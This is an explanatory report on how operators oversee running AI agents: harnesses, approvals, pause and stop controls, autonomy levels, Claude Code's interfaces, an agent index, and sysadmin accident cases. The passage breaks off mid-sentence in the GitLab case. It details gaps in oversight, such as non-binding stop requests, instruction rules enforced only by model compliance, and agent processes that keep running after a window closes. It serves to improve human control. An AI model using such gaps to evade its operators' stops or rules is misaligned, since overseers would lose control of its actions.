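# Human control interfaces for deployed AI agents: command-line tools and graphical panels

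## How people control a running AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that act on files, websites or other systems. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs an answer from a person. A single instruction can therefore lead to hundreds of actions, and the person who gave it needs a way to approve, watch, redirect or halt them.

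The operator is the person responsible for the running agent, whether a software developer, a system administrator or an office worker. Operators control agents through three kinds of interface. In a command line, also called a terminal, the operator types commands and reads text in sequence. An application programming interface (API) lets other software send the agent instructions and control commands. A graphical panel, on a desktop, web page or phone, shows the agent's state and has controls the operator can select.

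### The parts of an agent

An agent's model reads and writes text, but it cannot open a file or send a message on its own. To act, it produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as "delete" and a file's location. Separate software, called the harness, carries out the request. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, defines the harness by four jobs. It stands between the model's output and any outside action, keeps track of the work from one model call to the next, limits which actions the model can take, and holds memory and the means of recovery outside the model.

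The meaning of "harness" varies slightly. Anthropic's post uses it for the instructions and guardrails around the model, while *Scaling Managed Agents*, by the company's engineers, uses it for the loop that calls the model and passes on its tool calls. Liu's definition covers both. *Scaling Managed Agents* also defines a session as the log of everything that happened in a run. The harness only adds to this log. The part an operator is most likely to read is the trace, which contains the agent's stated reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

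Liu describes the harness as a loop. It assembles the instructions and history, sends them to the model, separates plain text from tool calls in the reply, checks the calls against its permission rules, runs the ones that pass, and adds the results to the session before calling the model again. Liu divides the harness into eight layers, with the operator's controls spread over several: buttons and messages in the outermost, approvals in another, stop conditions in a third, and saved checkpoints in a fourth. A pause button works only if the loop can halt and record where it stopped.

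### An example: tidying a shared folder

Suppose an office of twelve people keeps its documents in one shared online folder, which has grown to about 4,000 files. The office manager gives an agent access and an instruction: delete the duplicates, and move everything from finished projects into an archive. She is the operator. (The case is invented.)

She can first step in before the agent does anything, by setting rules. For instance, she can let the agent read and move files freely but delete one only with her consent. The harness then sends the model her instruction and a list of the available tools. The model returns a tool call to list the folder's contents, and the harness runs it and sends back the names, sizes and dates of the files.

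The model drafts a plan to delete 310 duplicate files and move 1,200 old ones. If the harness pauses the run at this stage, the user can edit or reject the plan. She might notice that the agent has marked "Budget" and "Budget (1)" as duplicates, although a colleague keeps the second version for a client.

When the model produces a tool call to delete the file "Budget (1)", the call is only text, and the file is still in the folder. The harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, checks the call against the user's rules. It then runs the call, refuses it, or shows a permission prompt, which pauses the run until the user approves or rejects that one action. The storage service removes the file only after the harness runs the call.

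The harness records the result and the loop continues to the next file. While the agent runs, the user can message it to leave client budgets alone, pause it, open the folder and sort the budgets herself, or stop the run. Afterwards she can read the trace and restore a deleted file if the storage service keeps deleted files for a time.

### The controls, and how they differ

| Control | When the operator uses it | What happens to the run |
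|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Before the run, or as a change during it | The harness allows, refuses or queries whole classes of action |
| Approving a plan | After the agent drafts it, before the first change | The run waits, then goes ahead with many steps on one answer |
| Approving an action | When one tool call is pending | The run waits for an answer about that call |
| Redirecting | During the run | The agent carries on with a new or corrected instruction |
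| Pausing | During the run | The run halts, keeps its place and can resume |
| Taking over | During the run | The operator does the work directly, and may hand it back |
| Stopping | During the run | The run ends, possibly with work half done |
| Undoing | After an action has taken effect | The operator reverses the change, where that is possible |

People can set rules for an agent in two ways that are easy to confuse. An office manager can withhold the delete tool, in which case the harness refuses every deletion the model attempts. She can also write "never delete client files" in the agent's instructions, but this works only if the model follows them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) makes this point about the instruction files that several coding agents read at the start of a session, which are enforced only by the model's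 own compliance. A stop command can likewise be either a request that the model has to read and obey or a halt that the harness or operating system carries out regardless of what the model does.

Rules and approvals are also the most common controls in products. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users set the agent's scope (which folders or services it can reach), 15 ask for approval during the run, and 14 accept written rules. Users have to anticipate problems when they write rules, be attentive when they approve an action, and notice when a task needs more than its scope limits allow. The survey classified security mechanisms and had no category for pausing, takeover or undoing, so it doesn't show how common those controls are.

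*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, after which the process resumes. Pausing and taking over are both interventions. An emergency stop is not, because it ends the process, and neither is reconfiguration, because it changes the system permanently. Herrmann's example is a car that parks itself. The driver may halt it while preschoolers walk past, take the wheel to keep it off the soil around a tree, or have it change direction earlier for this one manoeuvre. Similarly, the office manager could pause the agent working on the folder while a colleague saves a document, sort the client budgets by hand, or forbid deletions in one subfolder until the run ends.

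Herrmann treats an expiry as essential to a temporary rule change, because people forget to switch things back. Agent products often leave such changes in place. A user who clicks "always allow" to get past a prompt widens the agent's permissions, and Wang and colleagues found no systematic mechanism for narrowing them again.

Whether an agent's action can be undone depends more on the system it acts in than on the agent. Liu recommends that institutions make changes to shared data reversible. This is practical for a storage folder with a recycle bin but much harder for an email to a client.

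### Approving each step, or watching

An operator may use the same screen to approve each of an agent's actions or to watch the agent and interrupt it. If the operator does nothing, an agent that needs approval waits, while an agent that is only being watched proceeds. To stop a harmful action, an operator who is watching has to notice the problem, understand it and react before the action takes effect. This can be too slow, because an agent can delete a file in well under a second and may delete several more while the operator reads one line of the trace.

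Approval has its own weakness because it shows the work one piece at a time. In the folder example, the mistake is about what counts as a duplicate, which is easier to see in the plan than in three hundred similar prompts to delete one file each. Anthropic gives a similar reason for Plan Mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code, saying that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts and tend to most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy. In Plan Mode, the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent carries it out, and can still intervene later.

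Many users gradually move from approving an agent's actions to watching it work. A usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users of Claude Code let every action through automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share grows with experience, as The Decoder reported in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, though The Decoder describes the increase as modest. The increase suggests that these users haven't simply stopped paying attention, but it doesn't show whether they interrupted in time. Since August 2026, Claude Code on several plans has started by default in a mode that replaces routine manual review, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now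 the default in Claude Code*.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much an operator has to do depends partly on the agent's design. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which depends on what its tools let it do. A very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has low autonomy.

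Scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Other scales grade autonomy by the agent's performance or role, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares these approaches. Feng and colleagues grade it by the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a single agent and a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

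At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent divide the work under a plan that the user can edit, and the user can take over the agent's share at any point. At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out most of the work and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over.

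At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan without inviting comment and returns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or needs consent for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an observer who can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Moving up the scale therefore removes controls as well as prompts. With a level 5 version of the folder agent, the office manager could only read a log of deletions and either let them continue or end the run. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, though they allow for exceptions, such as an agent in a closed environment whose actions cannot affect the outside world.

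The levels describe what the designers intended, but people may behave differently. An approver who consents to everything is in practice close to an observer. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem and note that a level 4 agent which needs only a simple approval to complete a risky task is about as dangerous as a level 5 agent that needs none. A single level can also be too coarse, because an agent can be at different levels for different actions. Claude's users, for example, can set permissions for each kind of action, so that the agent reads a calendar freely but has to ask before it sends an invitation.

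Measuring an agent's level is harder still. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing help from a user. The least help it needs to succeed determines its level. This test doesn't fit their own definition well, because it largely measures capability. A strong agent whose designers require it to ask permission could pass without help if the testers switched that requirement off.

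### What developers do in practice

The list of controls and the levels describe what an operator could do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports what operators actually do. In July and August 2025, the researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom used agents daily. They found four forms of oversight work.

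Developers set controls in advance, although some put in far more effort than others. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, while another had never changed the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, no matter what they configured.

They also planned with the agent, challenging its drafts and splitting large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. When the agent kept misunderstanding the task, they sometimes wrote the central code themselves. They did this partly to reduce later review and repairs.

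Most participants did not make a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked mostly skimmed. Participants noticed problems through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Two participants found redirecting an agent mid-task inefficient and unreliable, and one said he would stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Participants discussed later review more than any other form of oversight. It meant reading the changed code, running tests, and repeating much of this after each fix, since the agent might have altered something else. One participant read and approved every line. Others took shortcuts, including treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. This is risky because the plan is written before the work, and only the trace or the result can show whether the agent followed it.

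The study had only 17 participants, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the questions partly shaped the division into four, as Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge. The finding that few people watched their agents live needs the most caution. The researchers suspect this was because participants usually gave agents small jobs on production software, which one participant said took "a few dozen seconds to a minute". Only a few described runs of 15 to 25 minutes. By early 2026 the longest Claude Code sessions were passing forty minutes, according to Digital Watch, and habits formed on one-minute jobs may not carry over to sessions that long.

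Relying on later review also doesn't transfer easily from code to other work. A developer can usually inspect an agent's changes before they reach anyone else. But the folder agent works directly on files that twelve people are using, so "Budget (1)" is already gone by the time someone reviews the run.

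## Where command lines, APIs and graphical panels differ

"Terminal" and "panel" each cover several design choices that a product can make separately. For example, a terminal program can have menus, and a phone app can be little more than a text box. People often describe the terminal as the expert's way to control an agent and the panel as the easy way, which oversimplifies the difference.

### Four properties behind the names

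Operators give instructions either by typing them or by selecting from options on the screen. Typing requires the operator to know what to type. Selecting is easier, but it limits the operator to the options the designer included.

An interface reports back either as sequential text or as a display of the current state. In sequential text, new lines push older ones up the screen. If an office manager switched off confirmation prompts for deletions an hour ago, the line recording this may now be several hundred lines back. A display of the current state would keep the words "deletions allowed" in view for as long as they were true.

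An interface can also be local, running on the same computer as the harness, or remote, connecting to the harness over a network. Terminals can be remote too. Administrators have long used the SSH (secure shell) protocol to log in to another computer and type commands there.

The last property is scriptability, which is whether another program can operate the control without a person present. A script could pause the folder agent every night at eleven, before the backup starts. If the only pause control is a button on a screen, someone has to be there at eleven to click it.

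A classic terminal takes typed input, prints text in sequence and is easy to script. Users of a classic graphical panel select from options on a screen that shows the current state, but the panel is hard to script. An API is made for scripts and has no display of its own, so a person sees only what another program displays.

### Products that mix the properties

Claude Code is a good test of these distinctions because its terminal, desktop, web and phone versions all run on the same engine, according to Anthropic. Differences between the versions therefore come mostly from their interfaces.

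Even the terminal version breaks the classic pattern, because the operator can select options and see the current state without leaving the command line. Anthropic explains that a status bar always shows the current permission mode, which determines which actions need approval, and that the operator presses Shift+Tab to move through the modes. Some commands also open a menu inside the terminal. A script can still set the mode by passing it as an option when it starts the program.

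The desktop app is a panel with an ordinary terminal in one of its panes. It lacks an interactive screen for managing permission rules, an important control that the terminal does provide, even though such menus are more typical of panels. In the terminal, the command "/permissions" opens this screen. In the desktop app, the same command returns a message that it isn't available, and Anthropic tells users to edit the settings files directly or go back to the terminal.

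The Remote Control feature lets the operator connect a phone or browser to a session running on another computer. The operator types messages into a chat box and reads the replies in order, which is closer to using a classic terminal than a classic panel. Yet according to Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control*, commands that only produce text, including "/exit", work from the phone, while those that open a menu in the terminal don't.

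In a chat box or terminal, it is also hard to tell a halt from a request, because both look like ordinary typed text. "/exit" goes to the harness, while "please stop now" goes to the model.

### What each version offers

The table compares the four versions with two other ways of controlling the same agent. The Agent SDK (software development kit) is a library developers use to run the agent from their own programs. The administrator settings, which combine a web page of switches with policy files on employees' computers, are the nearest thing to an enterprise console in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code.

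| Interface | What the operator can see | What the operator can change | What it reaches | Skills and rights needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | The conversation as text, and a status bar with the permission mode | All permission modes, permission rules, and whatever a script can start | Sessions on the computer where the operator is logged in | Knowledge of the commands, and a login on that computer |
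| Desktop app | The conversation at several levels of detail, changes file by file, and background tasks | Stopping, correcting, most permission modes, and comments on changed lines | Sessions on that computer, on other machines through SSH, and in the cloud | Ordinary app skills for most tasks, and a login for each remote machine |
| Web page | Cloud sessions, and local sessions connected through Remote Control | New instructions, and three permission modes for cloud sessions | The operator's own sessions, from any browser | A signed-in account |
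| Phone app | The same sessions, with alerts | New instructions and text commands, but not terminal menus | The operator's own sessions, from anywhere with a connection | A signed-in account, and on company plans an administrator's consent to Remote Control |
| Agent SDK | Whatever the developer's program displays | Whatever the developer's program allows | The agents that the program runs | Programming, and credentials for the model |
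| Administrator settings | The organisation's policies | Default and forbidden modes, remote access, and access to websites | All the computers or accounts that the organisation manages | Administrator rights, and often the ability to edit configuration files |

Some differences depend on where the agent runs. In a cloud session, which runs on Anthropic's servers by default, file edits are approved in advance. The operator can't select Manual mode, which requires approval before each change, even in the desktop app. In a local session, the operator can take over by editing a file in the app's file pane. In a cloud or SSH session, the pane is view-only, and Anthropic advises asking the agent to make the edit.

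Only the terminal and the SDK offer a mode called "dontAsk", which refuses any action that the operator hasn't approved in advance. This suits a script that runs overnight, when nobody is there to answer a prompt. According to Anthropic, when an SDK developer chooses this mode, the harness never calls the developer's own approval function.

The administrator settings have the widest reach. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a company that uses Claude Code, changed the default permission mode for all 550 of its employees through these settings. If an administrator forbids a mode there, employees can't turn it back on.

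Using the settings takes some expertise. The same policy can come from Anthropic's servers, a device-management system or a file on the computer, and some of these sources take precedence over others. A computer ignores some settings if they come from the wrong source. On Linux, the desktop app rejects its entire policy file if anyone except the root user, the account with full rights over the machine, can write to it. Much of the work of controlling a graphical app across a company therefore happens in text files.

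### Five gaps between an operator and an agent

An operator can fail to control an agent for at least five reasons, and a different screen fixes only some of them.

The access gap is the difference between who might need to step in and who can. Suppose a developer's agent is running on a shared server and a colleague notices it deleting the wrong files. When the desktop app connects to the server, it installs a small helper program there, and only the developer's own account or root can connect to the helper. Anthropic's instructions for ending the processes also involve logging in as the developer. The colleague may therefore be unable to stop the agent, even if they understand the problem.

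In a gap in functions, the operator has access to the agent but the interface lacks the control. Examples include the missing Manual mode in cloud sessions and the colleague on the phone who can't open the menu for choosing a session.

A graphical panel can leave out information about what the agent did. The desktop app's Thinking view shows the model's reasoning but keeps its tool calls collapsed, while its Verbose view is meant for working out why the agent took a particular action. A user in the Thinking view can read a sensible account of the work without seeing the command that deletes a folder. In a cloud session, a comparison with the project's main version may also omit changes that the agent hasn't yet uploaded.

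Speed is the time between the start of a problem and when the operator's command takes effect. Relying on phone alerts can lengthen this time. The model decides when to send an alert, typically when a long task finishes or when it needs a decision. The user can switch alerts on or off, but otherwise can only ask for them in the instructions. The phone's focus or battery-saving settings can then delay the alert. A model that has mistaken a client's budget for a duplicate is unlikely to send an alert about deleting it, because the deletion looks like part of the job.

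The last difference is whether a control binds the agent, meaning that it takes effect whatever the model does. The desktop app has one control of each kind, almost side by side. The stop button is binding and interrupts the agent immediately, while the model reads a correction typed into the message box only after the current action is complete. If that action is a command that deletes 310 files, the model may not read the correction until all of them are gone.

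According to Anthropic, a deny rule, which forbids a class of actions, blocks them in every permission mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. The rule works the same way whether the operator wrote it in a terminal or a text editor.

Most people would probably first try to stop an agent by closing the window, but the effect depends on where the agent runs. Closing the terminal that runs a local Remote Control session ends the session. A cloud session continues after the operator closes the app or shuts down the computer. In an SSH session, the agent's process on the remote machine keeps running after the operator quits the desktop app.

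The operator can end that process by archiving the session while the app is still connected, or by logging in to the remote machine and using the "kill" command. Anthropic says to kill the agent's processes before the helper's, because otherwise a command that the agent was running can keep going. Programs that the agent left in the background may need to be ended separately.

A better screen could narrow the gaps in information and speed and add missing functions. But it can't give the colleague a login, and it can't end a process on another machine unless the software behind the screen does.

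### What 30 agents document

Claude Code is one product with unusually detailed documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, chosen from 95 candidates. To be included, an agent had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without software engineering skills, carry out several steps without continuous supervision, and be able to change something in its environment. The list has 12 chat applications with tools, five agents that mainly operate a browser or device, and 13 enterprise platforms on which companies build agents for their own work.

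Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The researchers relied on public documents, demonstrations and what they could see of the interface, and didn't test whether any control worked. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The AI Agent Index describes the products as of 31 December 2025.

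The Index found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four had no documented stop option even though they ran autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The other six are in neither count, so these figures don't mean that ten agents had no stop control. The counts also don't show how many controls work, since a documented stop button might take effect too late or leave a background task running. Some agents might also have a stop button on screen that isn't documented.

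Staufer and colleagues report that some enterprise platforms allow an operator only to stop all agents or to withdraw the deployment. Suppose a company runs forty agents there and one begins sending incorrect invoices. The operator has to choose between halting the other thirty-nine as well and letting the invoices go out while someone looks for another solution. People may hesitate to use a stop control that also halts unaffected agents, even if it works perfectly.

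These platforms also tend to provide graphical controls for designing an agent rather than for intervening while it runs. Eight of the 13 have a visual canvas on which staff arrange an agent's triggers and actions. Once a company deploys the agent, an incoming email or a change in a database can start it with no person involved. HubSpot Breeze requires approval for actions by default when someone creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can run without it. For many of the enterprise agents, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether an operator can monitor individual runs.

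Three command-line agents required explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands, while four browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Five of the 30 agents offered a "watch mode", in which the user supervises critical actions live. Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet gave users no easy way to intervene or steer between the initial request and the end of the task.

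The two groups differ in much more than their interfaces, so this is not clear evidence that terminals keep people in closer control. Command-line agents mostly serve developers and act on files, while browser agents mostly serve consumers and act on websites. An agent that clicks through forty pages to find a flight would be too tedious to use if it asked about every click.

The design of Claude Code's desktop app suggests that approval rules depend more on what the agent acts on than on the type of interface. In Manual mode, the app prompts the user before each change to a file. On the web, it prompts once for each new site, with the choices "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny", and it still requires the user's input before a purchase on an approved site. So one graphical panel contains something close to both practices that the Index found.

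At least one of the Index's findings is already out of date. Its entry for Claude Code records that users must give permission for running commands and editing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default, except for enterprise customers, who still had to choose it. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with classifier review, in which a second AI model allows or blocks each action. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. Both the command-line agent and its graphical counterpart now usually take sensitive steps without asking the user.

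The Index also lists Claude Code's interface as a chatbot in a terminal, while the current documentation covers all the versions in the table above. Products change quickly, so the figures for stop controls may also have risen or fallen.

### The argument for panels

The argument for graphical panels is that an operator with one is more likely to step in before an agent does harm. This argument depends on five premises.

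1. More of the people responsible for agents can use a panel than a terminal. This is easy to believe of the office manager, who may never have opened a terminal. But being able to open a panel doesn't mean being able to supervise an agent with it. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, while thinking aloud. The researchers had chosen simple tasks, and participants generally completed them. They still struggled, partly because the agents' abilities didn't match what they expected and partly because the agents presumed their trust without earning it.

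2. People understand what an agent is doing faster from a panel. That depends on what the panel shows. Participants in the same study also had trouble with the sheer amount of communication from the agents. Panels differ greatly from one another, too. Shome and colleagues contrast Lovable, which gives most of its screen to a preview of the website that the user is building, with Cursor, which gives most of its screen to code. A non-programmer would probably spot a broken page sooner in Lovable, but the preview wouldn't reveal that the agent had put a password in the code.

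3. Faster understanding leads to better intervention. It does so only if there is time to act, which a fast deletion may not allow, and something to act with. The users of Comet could understand its mistake at once and still have no easy way to redirect it.

4. The stop button binds the agent. The button might only send the model a request to stop, and the user would see no difference until the model ignored it. A terminal command that makes the harness halt the run would bind just as well as a button that does so, which means this premise isn't really about panels.

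5. The display doesn't create false confidence. A tidy list of running agents can look complete when it isn't. Claude Code's terminal and desktop versions each keep their own list of sessions. Anthropic gives the example of a user with nine sessions open in terminals and two in the desktop app. If the user asks in one desktop session what else is running, the app's session tool finds only the other desktop session. The nine terminal sessions may all be editing files in the same project.

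The case for panels therefore rests mainly on the claims about how a display affects its user's understanding and false confidence. Shome and colleagues' study can't settle either claim, since none of its participants used a terminal. It does show that a graphical agent can complete a task while leaving its user confused, so designers should be cautious about treating completed tasks as evidence that users were supervising the agent.

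### The argument for terminals

Supporters of terminals argue that an operator with only a panel will sometimes lack an important control. The argument has three premises, and it doesn't depend on the claim that everyone should use a terminal.

1. Commands are exact and repeatable. An administrator can write a command down, test it on a quiet day and give it to a colleague, who will get the same result if the conditions are the same. Instructions for clicking through a panel are harder to pass on, particularly when the next update moves the button. The objection is that much of what people type into an agent's terminal isn't a command at all. "Leave the client budgets alone" is ordinary English, and the model has to interpret it. The precision of the command line extends to options, slash commands and shell commands, but it doesn't extend to conversation with the model.

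2. Commands can act in bulk. A short script can stop two hundred agents with about as much effort as one. It can also stop the wrong two hundred, and the same speed that helps in an emergency leaves less time to notice a mistake. Bulk action isn't unique to terminals either. Some enterprise platforms in the Index offered a stop for all agents and nothing finer, and Garner Health changed 550 people's settings through a central policy.

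3. A terminal may still work when the panel fails. If the desktop app freezes while its agent is running on a remote server, the operator can log in to the server and end the processes there. This requires the right login, knowledge of which processes to end and in what order, and a working network. A terminal on the operator's own computer can't kill a process on Anthropic's servers. Nor does the fallback have to be a terminal. For a desktop app that won't quit, Anthropic directs Windows users to Task Manager, which is itself a graphical panel.

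The Task Manager example suggests that the operator of a frozen app benefits from a second route to the agent's process, one that doesn't pass through the failed software. A terminal on the server often provides this, but the terminal pane inside the desktop app may not, because it can freeze with the rest of the window.

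## What system administration and past accidents show about terminals and panels

Researchers have almost never compared terminals with panels for intervening in a running AI agent. But system administrators, who keep an organisation's computers working, have chosen between the two for decades, and operators have made expensive mistakes with both. These people typed or clicked each action themselves, while an agent's operator mostly supervises actions that a model chose. The evidence from their work therefore applies most directly when an agent's operator gives a command, such as stopping a run or changing a rule.

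### Recalling a command and recognising an option

Shneiderman (1983), in *Direct Manipulation*, says computer users need two kinds of knowledge. They need to know what the system can do, such as delete a line or move a sentence, which is much the same in every text editor. They also need to know the syntax, the exact form in which to type each command. Syntax is arbitrary, so people learn it by rote and forget it unless they use it often. Shneiderman was using half a dozen editors a week, and "K" kept a file in one of them but killed it in another.

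His alternative, direct manipulation, lets users act on a visible object instead of describing the action in a command. The object stays on the screen while users move it or press a labelled button, and they work in small, fast, reversible steps whose effects they see at once. His favourite example is driving. A driver turns the wheel and watches the road, and it would be absurd to type "LEFT 30 DEGREES" and then a second command to find out where the car was.

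Another of Shneiderman's examples is closer to stopping an agent. A Honeywell control system showed the manager of a refinery or power station a coloured diagram of the plant, with red lines for readings outside the normal range. Pressing one numbered button brought up the faulty part in more detail. Shneiderman argues that with this design, nobody has to remember complex commands in an emergency that happens once a year. Many operators will need to stop an agent about as rarely.

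Shneiderman also cites Roberts, who found that people took half as long with display editors, which show a full page of text, as with line editors, which show one line at a time. This result supports displaying the current state, but it doesn't favor graphical panels over terminals, because both can do this. People still run vi, one of Shneiderman's examples of a display editor, inside terminals.

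Terminals and panels tend to lead to different errors. In a terminal, a small typo can change how much a command affects. On many systems, "rm client*" deletes every file whose name starts with "client". With a space before the asterisk, it deletes almost every file in the folder. In a panel, the user is more likely to pick the item next to the right one, or to misunderstand what a box on a form means.

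Pointing prevents some mistakes because, as Hutchins, Hollan and Norman note in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, a user can't point at an object that doesn't exist. But a user can easily point at the wrong object, and a command run on the wrong object usually does more damage than one that fails with an error message. In *A Layered Interaction Analysis of Direct Manipulation*, Nielsen disputes the claim that direct manipulation systems hardly need error messages. He says errors are frequent and the messages often poor, perhaps because designers believed the claim.

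Shneiderman himself warns that a picture can mislead users, who may grasp the analogy quickly and then draw wrong conclusions about what they can do. Icons also take up space, and an experienced user may prefer a list of 50 document names to ten icons with shortened names.

Agent panels often lack the main feature of direct manipulation because they display the conversation with the agent. The office manager cares about the files in the shared folder, but she can't act on them directly in a panel that shows only messages about them.

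### What administrators preferred

In 2006, Takayama and Kandogan published a survey on trust and administrators' choice of interface. Kandogan, Haber and colleagues (2009) write in *Studying Reactive, Risky, Complex, Long-Spanning, and Collaborative Work* that the survey grew out of watching administrators struggle with tools that worked unreliably or reported incorrect data. They wanted to know whether trust affected which tools people used. The survey reached about 100 administrators through online newsgroups and professional organisations, and asked them to compare the command-line and graphical tools they used regularly.

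The administrators rated command-line tools significantly higher than graphical ones for trustworthiness, reliability, robustness, accuracy and speed. The survey also asked about ease of use and likeability, but Kandogan and colleagues do not report a significant difference for either. They conclude that trust in these tools depends mainly on how well administrators think the tools perform, and less on how they feel about them. Some respondents still had strong feelings, and one wrote "Please NO MORE GUI!" (graphical user interface).

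Voronkov, Martucci and Lindskog (2019) report in *System Administrators Prefer Command Line Interfaces, Don't They?* that 65 percent of the 101 participants in that survey mainly used command lines. Their own 2018 survey asked 300 administrators about firewalls, which control the traffic that enters and leaves a network, and found nearly the opposite. Seventy percent mainly used a graphical interface and 24 percent mainly used a command line, while 60 percent preferred a graphical interface and 32 percent preferred a command line.

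| Self-rated firewall skill | Respondents | Preferred graphical | Preferred command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 | 70% | 25% |
| Intermediate | 114 | 63% | 26% |
| Advanced | 114 | 57% | 38% |
| Expert | 52 | 54% | 33% |

The preference for panels weakened with skill, but a small majority of the experts still preferred them. This fits poorly with the idea that terminals are for experts and panels are for everyone else.

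The first survey covered system administration in general and the second covered one task, so they don't show that administrators changed their minds between 2006 and 2018. Voronkov and colleagues suggest that firewall panels had improved and that most respondents were generalists. Almost three-quarters spent four hours a week or less on firewalls. Respondents praised panels 44 times as good for occasional use, and one made the same point as Shneiderman about forgotten syntax, saying that a panel saved him from remembering commands for a small part of his job. However, all the respondents were volunteers, and about 80 percent came from a single Reddit forum.

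Habit also affects what people prefer. Of the 209 respondents who mainly used a panel, 169 preferred panels, and of the 73 who mainly used a command line, 61 preferred the command line. Probably some had chosen the interface they liked and others had come to like the one they learned first.

The respondents' comments on particular tasks are more useful for designing agent controls. They favoured panels for monitoring traffic, inspecting existing rules and creating single rules, and command lines for bulk changes and unusual cases. They most often praised panels for giving a better understanding or overview of the configuration (124 mentions) and command lines for automation (64). An operator watching one agent is doing something like the panel tasks, and an administrator changing the permissions of two hundred agents is doing something like the command-line tasks.

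Both interfaces can also hide what is happening. Some respondents complained that panels crash or freeze, and one said it can be impossible to tell whether a panel is still applying an update. In an older study that Voronkov and colleagues cite, security staff described graphical tools that wrote configuration files which sometimes had no effect. An agent panel with that fault might display a new deny rule that the harness wasn't applying. Xu, Pandey and Klemmer (2016) argue in *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* that text files give little guidance to administrators who don't already understand the system.

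### Experiments on performance

Preferences don't show which interface people perform better with, and controlled comparisons are rare. Thompson, Rantanen and colleagues compared a textual and a visual interface for intrusion detection, the task of spotting attacks in network data, in the experiment reported in *Command line or pretty lines?* (2007). The textual interface gave users better control over the analysis of details, while the visual one made new attacks easier to discover by giving an overview of the network. Thompson and colleagues recommend combining the two, as do Voronkov and colleagues for firewalls.

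*Nimble Cybersecurity Incident Management through Visualization and Defensible Recommendations* reports that participants in an experiment by Thompson generally performed better with command-line tools. It also describes a study by Goodall in which novices were more accurate with a visual tool than with text and tables, but that study didn't test a terminal.

These experiments cover how people find a problem. Intervening also involves stopping the problem before it causes damage, which the participants didn't have to do. Accident reports show more about that step, though only for a few cases. Organisations publish them mostly after large failures, so the reports can't show which interface fails more often.

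### Amazon S3: a mistyped input

Amazon S3 stores files for other companies' websites and apps. On the morning of 28 February 2017, its billing system was running slowly, and an employee set out to remove a small number of servers with a command. The employee was authorised to do this and was following an established playbook, according to the *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. At 9:37 the employee entered one of the command's inputs incorrectly, and it removed more servers than intended. Some of these supported the index that records where every file in the region is.

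The command was valid, so the tool carried it out. AWS then had to fully restart the index and a second system. It hadn't done this in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than expected. S3 was working normally again at 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the mistake.

The accident shows a limit to the argument that commands are exact and repeatable. The playbook made the procedure repeatable, but someone still had to enter the inputs correctly each time.

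A panel also failed. For the first two hours, AWS staff couldn't update the status of individual services on the company's public dashboard because the console for editing it depended on S3. They used Twitter and a banner on the dashboard instead. AWS later changed the console to run across several regions.

AWS also changed the tool behind the command so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity.

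### GitLab: the right command on the wrong server

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss code. On 31 January 2017, its engineers were repairing the standby copy of the main database, which had fallen behind the live one. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the repair starts with emptying the standby's data directory. An engineer did this correctly, but the program that should then have copied the data across hung without any useful message. It was waiting for the live server, which was normal, but the engineers didn't know that.

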